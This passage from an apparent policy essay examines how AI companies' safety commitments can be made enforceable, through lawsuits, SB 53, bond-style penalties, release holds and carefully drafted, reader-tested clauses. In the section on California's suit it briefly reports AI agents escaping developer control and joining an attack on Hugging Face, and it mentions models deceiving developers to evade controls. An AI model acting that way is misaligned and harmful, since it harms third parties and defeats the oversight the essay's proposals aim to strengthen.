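If OpenAI wanted the narrower duty, it could replace the second sentence with a named autonomy test and a passing score, and treat the duty as applying whenever it hadn't run the test. The limit of 100 would slow internal testing, so OpenAI might want a higher number. Either way, it would have had to decide in April 2025 what it meant.

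OpenAI describes monitoring all agentic use of its later Astra model, including during training and evaluation, and says this monitoring can trigger a security response to interrupt dangerous activity. This is much closer to what the old clause appeared to require.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of the company's AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. However, unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state can base a claim under it on violations of other laws.

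The complaint uses OpenAI's own commitments mostly as evidence of deception. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the complaint's opening paragraphs don't identify those policies.

California can argue that the overall impression was false without proving that OpenAI broke a particular clause, as it would have to in a suit for breach of a framework. It can therefore avoid the kind of dispute that followed GPT-5.3-Codex. The nuisance claim does not depend on a promise, because it concerns the danger to the public.

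SB 53 would also have been hard to apply to the attack itself. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. So a company that lost control of hundreds of agents could reasonably doubt whether it had to report it.

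Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The state alleges, but has not yet proven, that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted every customer who was misled, they could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it is seeking binding orders to change the company's practices, and these orders could matter more than the fines.

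### Misled customers and investors

PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI under deception law on 1 June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The case concerns harms such as self-harm and violence, not safety frameworks, but the same kind of claim could be made about a framework that a company advertised but didn't follow.

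Breaking a promise isn't usually deceptive in itself. The state generally has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it let people go on believing it was keeping the promise when it wasn't. A company that openly withdraws a commitment is therefore fairly safe from a deception claim, even if people relied on the commitment. The state may also have to show that the statement mattered to customers, which may be hard for a policy on insider threats because few people read one before choosing a chatbot.

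Securities law gives investors a similar claim. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. If a statement like that in a company's offering documents were false, shareholders could sue, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

Vague promises are also less likely to carry legal consequences. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a US appeals court rejected a claim by a health insurer's shareholders because it thought no reasonable investor would rely on the company's general statements about its commitment to compliance and integrity. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, however, a federal judge let shareholders pursue BP over more specific descriptions of its safety programme. A company therefore takes on much less legal risk by writing "we take safety seriously" than by writing "we test every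 model before release".

Investors also have to show that they lost money because of the false statement. Jiang and colleagues found that missing a corporate climate target had no detectable effect on share prices. If markets react to missed AI commitments in the same way, shareholders will rarely have losses to claim.

### The reward for vague promises

The problem with all of these routes is that a company that can be punished for breaking a commitment has a reason to write one that is impossible to break. For example, it can avoid almost all of the legal risk of "we will shut the model down within 12 hours" by writing "we may shut the model down" instead.

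There is some evidence that companies promise less when their promises have legal force. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary.

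Anthropic can reasonably argue that if the law had applied to its voluntary policy, its lawyers might have insisted on weakening it, leaving the public with one thin document instead of a thin one and a detailed one. The law does partly cover the voluntary policy, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern. But if Anthropic ignored a duty in that policy and admitted it, it would probably face no penalty under SB 53.

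Raising the penalties alone would give companies more reason to keep their commitments vague. With penalties capped at $1 million, a company loses little by being specific, but if the cap were $1 billion, a sensible lawyer would remove the dates and numbers from its framework.

One option is to set minimum contents for safety commitments by law. SB 53 lists ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use. But a company only has to describe "how" it approaches each one, and an approach can be very vague. A stronger law could require, for each severe risk, at least one measurable threshold, a stated response, and a deadline for that response.

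Dean Ball, a policy writer, argues that SB 53 is better for not being prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, but would like someone other than the companies to write them. In US accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for government-licensed private bodies to compete to develop AI standards. Nobody has built such a system for AI yet. In the meantime, a law could require companies to state a number without choosing it for them. A company could still pick a weak number, but everyone could see that it was weak.

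Regulators could also take questions about a framework from anyone, and could require the company to answer within 30 days and treat the answer as part of the text. Under such a system, someone could have asked OpenAI in April 2025 whether its cybersecurity safeguard depended on autonomy, and the answer would have settled the dispute before the model existed. New York's new office might be able to create a similar process through its rules. The European Commission can already demand information about a model and fine companies that don't supply it. A regulator would need to ignore trivial questions, or critics could overwhelm a company with them.

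Courts have another tool for unclear contracts, which is to read an ambiguity against whoever wrote it. Insurers lose many cases this way. If California applied the same rule to safety frameworks, OpenAI's admission that its wording was "ambiguous" would have counted against it. However, courts are often reluctant to punish someone under unclear rules, and a framework isn't a contract, so a legislature would probably have to adopt the rule explicitly. A company can also adopt it voluntarily:

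> If a duty in this framework has more than one reasonable meaning, the company will follow the strictest one until it publishes a clarification. The clarification will apply only to models that the company begins training after publishing it.

This doesn't address discretionary language such as "may shut down", because that language isn't ambiguous. Only a requirement for minimum contents, or a company willing to write "will" instead of "may", can fix that.

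### Consequences that need no court

A company can also attach a consequence to a missed commitment without relying on a lawsuit, most simply by holding a release until some condition is met. For example, its launch system could block public access to a model until a named reviewer has confirmed that the model card is online. The company loses nothing if it does the work on time, and a missed deadline doesn't require anyone to calculate damages.

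The reviewer shouldn't be someone whose bonus depends on the launch. The company could still disable the lock, since it owns the system, but someone would have to do this deliberately and leave a record. A hold also doesn't help with commitments that aren't tied to a release, such as a promise to publish a report every six months.

A missed commitment can trigger a payment. A sustainability-linked bond is a loan from investors whose interest rate usually rises if the borrower misses a stated environmental target. The Italian energy company Enel sold the first one in 2019. The target, the date and the size of the increase are in the bond's terms, and an outside auditor checks the result.

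Enel missed its emissions target for 2023 and had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point of interest on a number of these bonds. It blamed the energy crisis, during which Italy had burned more coal to save gas. That may have been a good excuse, but the bonds had no exception for it, so nobody had to decide whether to accept it.

The evidence that the bonds change behaviour is much weaker. *Who Pays for Sustainability?* (Kölbel and Lambillon, 2022) found that investors accepted lower interest on these bonds, and that borrowers' savings could exceed the penalty for missing the target. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion for ten years and saves 0.1 percentage points of interest a year because the bond looks green, for a total of $10 million. If it misses a target in year eight and pays an extra 0.25 points for the last two years, the penalty is $5 million, so it still comes out $5 million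 ahead.

*Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) examines two ways borrowers can reduce the penalty for missing a target. Borrowers can set the target date close to the end of the bond, so that they make few of the higher payments, or keep the right to repay the bond early.

An AI company could borrow on similar terms with these gaps closed. For Google's model cards, the terms might be:

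> Alphabet will pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of annual interest on this bond for each day on which the public can use a Google model that has no published model card. Each quarter, an auditor named in the bond will publish the number of such days. If Alphabet repays the bond early, it must first pay any extra interest it owes.

On $10 billion of bonds, the 22-day delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have cost Alphabet about $1.5 million. That is more than the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, and it would have required no investigation, but it is still tiny for a company that large.

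A small payment can make missed deadlines more likely. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could buy, and late pickups stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. An AI company might likewise treat $1.5 million as the price of launching three weeks early. To discourage this, the rate could rise each week, or the company could combine the payment with a hold on its next release.

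It is also odd for bondholders to earn more when a company neglects safety. The company could send the money to a fund for independent evaluators instead, though investors would then have less reason to check that it paid. In either case, the payment works only if the auditor can tell whether the company kept the commitment.

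## Drafting and testing a complete commitment

No auditor could reliably rule on the following promise, which would look at home in many safety frameworks:

> We will publish a safety assessment in a timely manner after a significant model release, as appropriate.

Real commitments contain similar wording. In its retired goal on Claude's Constitution, Anthropic planned to audit certain internal models "within a reasonable period of time" after deploying them. If the audit had come five months after deployment, nobody could have shown that it was late.

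### What forecasters know about wording

Forecasting platforms have had to deal with this problem for years. Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability of future events and get scored on their accuracy, so every question needs an answer that the forecasters will accept. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant, who can see everything that will happen, could answer it without asking what the words mean. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as decline. Asking whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings before 2050 works much better.

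The promise above is ambiguous in four places. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March and publishes two pages about it on 20 April. A clairvoyant would still have to ask whether 50 days is timely, whether the model was significant, whether two pages amount to a safety assessment, and whether an assessment was appropriate.

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* also warns against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, because a person under pressure will tend to choose vaguer ones. Determination clauses, which depend on the company's own conclusion, have this flaw. The checklist makes an exception for formal or well-defined terms, so a drafter can reduce the problem by requiring an officer to choose from a fixed list of answers.

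A contract can be poorly worded even when a lot of money depends on it. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that a $345 million bet on the prediction market Polymarket stalled after the US and Iran announced an interim agreement in June 2026, because the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a smaller bet, made in 2016, on restaurants selling lab-grown animal products. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle it.

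Such disputes are rare on Polymarket as a whole. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found formal disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 markets, or 0.31%, though these markets accounted for 8.6% of the money traded. Most Polymarket questions are simple ones about prices and sports results. Metaculus asks more varied questions and has annulled about 8% of them, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. About 4% of the questions their AI system wrote needed annulling, an estimate based on three failures in a hand-checked sample of 100. In all three cases, the source meant to supply the answer did not have it.

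Safety commitments are probably more like Metaculus questions than bets on a football score, so even a careful drafter should expect a few in every hundred to turn out to be ambiguous.

Mahrous also compared disputed contracts with similar undisputed ones. Each extra school grade of reading difficulty went with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of a dispute of those that used an automatic data feed. Contracts that mentioned any edge case had 3.8 times the odds of those that mentioned none, which Mahrous suggests is because writers add such clauses when they foresee trouble. Among contracts that mentioned edge cases, fuller coverage went with fewer disputes. These are correlations, but they suggest writing short sentences, naming the source, and completing any list of edge cases.

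### From one sentence to a clause

Suppose the promise belongs to an invented company, Larch AI. "We" becomes Larch, and its head of safety gets the job.

A "safety assessment" needs to include at least test scores, safeguards, and a signed finding on whether the model has crossed each of Larch's capability thresholds. Listing these parts is easier than requiring a "thorough" assessment, because the clairvoyant would ask how thorough. The list of required tests should come from Larch's framework as it stood 60 days before the release. Otherwise Larch could delete an embarrassing test the night before the release and still comply.

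The clause drops the word "significant" and covers every model, because people would argue over any definition of the word whenever Larch released a borderline model. To keep costs down, Larch may reuse an earlier model's scores after a small update, provided that it names the earlier model.

"In a timely manner" becomes 14 days, counted from the first use by outsiders. Seven or thirty days would be just as clear. Larch should have done most of the testing before release, so it mainly needs the two weeks to write up the results.

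"As appropriate" becomes two narrow exceptions, one for dangerous details and one for a short extension.

The original sentence omits where Larch will publish, who judges, and what happens if it publishes nothing. Metaculus covers some gaps like these with site-wide rules. For example, a deadline without a time zone is in UTC, and staff try to replace a source that no longer exists with an equivalent. A company's commitment has no such rules behind it, so the drafter has to include these details in the commitment itself.

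The finished clause might be:

> 1. Larch AI will publish a safety assessment of each model by 23:59 UTC on the 14th day after releasing it. Larch's head of safety is responsible for this.
> 2. Larch has released a model once anyone except its employees and contracted testers can use it, whether or not Larch intended this and whatever it calls the release. Any change to a model's weights makes it a new model. Larch must still publish the assessment if it takes the model offline.
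> 3. An assessment is complete only if it contains (a) the model's score on every test that Larch's safety framework required 60 days before the release, (b) a list of the safeguards in use on the day of release, and (c) a finding, signed by the head of safety, of "crossed", "not crossed" or "cannot tell" for each capability threshold in that version of the framework. Larch may reuse an earlier model's scores if it names that model.
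> 4. Larch will publish the assessment on the Safety Assessments page of its website. If that page is offline, Larch can meet the deadline by emailing the assessment to the judge, who will publish it.
> 5. Larch may black out details in (a) or (b) that would help someone steal a model or get around a safeguard. It must mark each gap and send the judge the full text by the deadline. If the judge finds that a gap hides anything else, that part counts as missing.
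> 6. The chief executive may extend a deadline once, by up to 7 days, by publishing a signed reason on the same page before the deadline.
> 7. A change to this clause applies only to models that Larch releases at least 60 days after publishing the change.
> 8. The judge is Calder Audit. Neither the firm nor anyone working on a verdict may have a financial interest in Larch beyond the fee for this work, which Larch will publish. The judge will save a copy of the page at each deadline and publish it with a verdict on its own website within 7 days. If this clause has more than one reasonable meaning, the judge will apply the strictest. If Calder cannot act, Larch's board will name a replacement under the same rules within 30 days.
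> 9. If Larch has not delivered a complete assessment by the deadline, the verdict is "missed", whatever the reason and whether or not the judge has published anything. The verdict becomes "late" when Larch publishes a complete assessment.
> 10. While a model's assessment is overdue, Larch will not accept new customers for that model or release any other.

This version is much longer than the original, but most releases will need only the first few paragraphs. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle. Calder could check an ordinary assessment in about that time, but redactions would take longer.

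### Ten events

In each of these invented cases, the clause has been in force for a year. If a case includes a release, it happens on 1 March 2027, so the assessment is due on 15 March.

| Event | Verdict | Deciding paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Larch opens a "research preview" to 40 customers on 1 March. It launches the model fully on 20 April and publishes a complete assessment that morning. | Late by 36 days | 2 |
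| From 1 March, 900 employees use a new model, but nobody outside Larch can. | Nothing due | 2 |
| Larch publishes on 15 March but leaves out the list of safeguards. It adds the list on 19 March. | Late by 4 days | 3 |
| Larch publishes on time but blacks out how its filters recognise questions about weapons. It marks the gap and sends Calder the full text on time. | Kept, if Calder agrees that the details would help someone get around the filters | 5 |
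| Larch publishes on 18 March, having given no notice. | Late by 3 days | 1 |
| Larch publishes on 18 March, but the chief executive posted a signed extension of 7 days on 14 March. | Kept, with the extension noted | 6 |
| On 22 February Larch changes "14th day" to "60th day". It publishes the assessment on 30 March. | Late by 15 days | 7 |
| Larch takes the model offline on 3 March after users find a dangerous flaw, and never publishes an assessment. | Missed | 2 |
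| Larch's website fails on 15 March. It emails a complete assessment to Calder at 22:00 UTC. | Kept | 4 |
| On 1 March Larch gives a model it has already assessed a new mode in which the model can work alone for days. The weights don't change. | Nothing due | 2 |

Some of these verdicts are harsh. In the third case, Larch can't release anything for four days because of what may have been a clerical error. But if Calder had to decide whether the missing list mattered, Larch would argue that it didn't. A company that finds this too strict could give itself two working days to correct an omission.

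The two "nothing due" verdicts are arguably too lenient. A model that 900 employees use could be more dangerous than anything Larch sells, and a new mode can make the same weights much more capable. But the original promise covered only releases, so a faithful redraft does too. A drafter who wants to cover internal models should write a second clause with its own deadline, and could cover new modes by adding them to paragraph 2. Each addition would require more assessments, some of them unnecessary.

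### Two readers and twenty scenarios

The person who wrote a clause can't easily judge whether it is clear, because they know what they meant. A better test is to give it to people who didn't help write it and see whether they reach the same verdicts.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, define ambiguity in roughly this way, as disagreement among readers who apply a text to particular cases. Some of their methods are useful to a drafter. To find hard cases, they take two versions of a policy and invent an event that complies with one but violates the other. They also simulate readers in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist. For Larch, the pair might be a company lawyer and a critic of the company.

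The drafter writes about 20 scenarios, records the intended verdict for each, and keeps this answer key private. The two readers then work separately, giving a verdict on each scenario and underlining the words they based it on.

Suppose Larch tests an early draft that lacks a time zone and has nothing about updated weights, models taken offline or accidental releases. To keep the arithmetic simple, the readers choose only between "missed" and "not missed":

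| | Second reader: missed | Second reader: not missed |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: missed | 8 | 2 |
| First reader: not missed | 2 | 8 |

They agree on 16 of 20 scenarios, or 80%. That sounds good, but two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

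Here *p*ₒ is the share of scenarios on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says "missed". Each reader said "missed" half the time. By chance, both would say "missed" in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the scenarios and "not missed" in another 0.25, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then

(0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

The four disagreements are about an assessment posted at 6 p.m. in California on the due date (already the next day in UTC), a small update to a model, a model taken offline after two days, and a server error that let the public use an unreleased model for 20 minutes. Larch adds a sentence or a few words for each of the first three and tries again. The readers now disagree only about the server error, because one of them thinks a company can't "release" a model by accident. They agree on 95% of the scenarios. One reader says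 "missed" 10 times and the other 9 or 11 times, so *p*ₑ is still 0.5, and kappa is

(0.95 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.9.

Larch then adds "whether or not Larch intended this". Somebody will presumably ask next about theft of the weights. The drafter has to stop revising at some point, so the clause specifies how Calder should handle a meaning nobody foresaw.

There is no agreed pass mark for kappa. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of whether doctors agree about broken shoulders, puts 0.6 at the top of the "moderate" band and describes the bands as arbitrary. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a study of cells in tumours, calls the same value "substantial". It is more useful to check whether each disagreement could happen in practice.

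Twenty scenarios are also too few for a precise figure. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) ÷ (*n*(1 − *p*ₑ)²)),

where *n* is the number of scenarios. This gives 0.6 ± 0.35 for the early draft and 0.9 ± 0.19 for the later one, so the ranges overlap a lot. Narrowing the second margin to 0.1 would take about 73 scenarios. The second score is also flattering, because Larch rewrote the clause to fix those particular scenarios. It should do the final test on new ones.

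The mix of scenarios also matters, because a drafter who writes mostly easy ones will get a high agreement rate and learn very little. If each reader says "missed" for only two of 20 scenarios, and never for the same one, they still agree 80% of the time. But *p*ₑ is now 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.11, which is worse than chance.

With a larger panel, the drafter can use Dong and colleagues' measure to find which scenario needs work. If a share *x* of the readers say "missed", the disagreement on that scenario is 4*x*(1 − *x*). It is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.36 when one reader in ten dissents, and 1 when the panel splits evenly.

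AI models can do the early rounds cheaply. He, Nadeem and colleagues found in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that rewriting ambiguous rules made a panel of AI judges significantly more consistent across 5,000 scenarios. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026), one model rewrites the rules while another looks for scenarios that are still ambiguous. The rewritten rules ended up with an explicit order of priority, which is worth copying when two paragraphs of a commitment could conflict.

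A drafter shouldn't just ask a model whether the clause is clear. Dong and colleagues found that such ratings failed on policies that were written to sound decisive but that people disagreed about how to apply. Simulated readers did much better, but Dong and colleagues have compared them with real people in only one policy area. AI readers may also all miss a loophole that a company's lawyer would find in minutes, so the last round of testing should use human readers.

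A clause can also score a perfect 1 and still be too weak to protect anyone.

### Duties that need a named judge

Some important duties can't pass the Clairvoyance Test. A clairvoyant who had read every document at Larch might not know whether the company had made "a strong argument for safety", because people who agree on all the facts can disagree about how strong an argument is. The same goes for whether a risk is acceptable, whether safeguards are adequate, and whether the response to an incident was proportionate.

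A drafter could replace these duties with something countable, such as an argument of at least 40 pages with three outside reviewers, but a weak argument could meet that standard. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts* describes the alternative of stating a principle and a procedure for applying it. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus does this by naming a person or group, called a Resolution Council, to decide the answer.

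For a safety commitment, everything except the judgement itself can still be exact:

> Before Larch releases a model that has crossed a capability threshold, the three panel members named in this framework will each answer one question in writing: "Is the argument that this model is safe strong enough for you to approve its release?" Larch will release the model only if at least two answer yes. A member who has not answered within 30 days of receiving the argument will be counted as answering no. Larch will publish the answers and reasons on the day of release.

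Anyone can see what the panel answered and whether Larch obeyed it, even though the panel members may be wrong and another panel might disagree. Larch gives up a lot of control, since two outsiders can block a launch by doing nothing for a month. A company that won't accept this could make the panel's answers advisory and still publish them.

The members must have no stake in the result. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that found some of the people who ruled on disputed Polymarket bets also held positions in them.

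A yes-or-no answer works well for a release but poorly for continuous work, such as running a security programme. For that, Homewood and colleagues suggest setting a target maturity level for each process and having a reviewer check whether the company has reached it. The levels need definitions, and the reviewer's judgement will still matter, but the company can choose the target before the review.

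### Checklist for drafters

There is some evidence that a checklist can identify problems in advance. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hall and Paschal in which an AI model scored prediction-market contracts for clarity against a written list of criteria. When a contract that later ended in dispute was compared with one that didn't, the scores correctly identified the disputed one about three times in four.

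- Could someone who knew every fact give the verdict without asking what a word means?
- Does the text name the company and the job title of the person responsible?
- Does the verb describe an act that leaves evidence?
- What must the deliverable contain, and what is the verdict if one part is missing?
- Does the duty cover previews, internal use, updates, new modes and accidents?
- Can outsiders see the event that starts the clock? If not, is there a calendar limit?
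- Does the deadline have a date, a time and a time zone?
- Where will the deliverable appear, and what happens if that place is offline?
- What may the company withhold, and who sees the full version?
- Who can grant an extension, for how long, and by when must they announce it?
- When does a change to the text take effect?
- Who judges, by what date, with what evidence, and who replaces them?
- What is the verdict if nobody publishes anything?
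- Does the consequence begin without anyone's permission?
- Does the summary promise exactly what the details promise?
- Have two outsiders tried the final wording on at least 20 new scenarios?

### Checklist for judges

- Declare any money, job or friendship that connects you to the company.
- Save the version of the text that governs this duty, and check whether the company has changed it since.
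- Before you look at what the company produced, write down what would count as kept and what would count as missed.
- Establish whether the duty arose at all, and work out the due date yourself.
- Look in the named place at the deadline and save a copy, even if the page is empty.
- Mark each required part as present or absent, without grading its quality.
- Accept an extension or waiver only if someone with the authority to grant it did so before the deadline.
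- Put any remaining question to the company in a form it can answer with yes or no, and set a date for the reply.
- If the words have two reasonable meanings and the text has no rule for choosing, publish the verdict under each.
- If the verdict is "undetermined", explain whether the facts are missing or the wording is unclear. Missing facts call for more access, and unclear wording calls for a new draft.
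- Put your opinion of whether the commitment was strong enough in a separate paragraph.
- Date the verdict, and update it if the deliverable turns up later.
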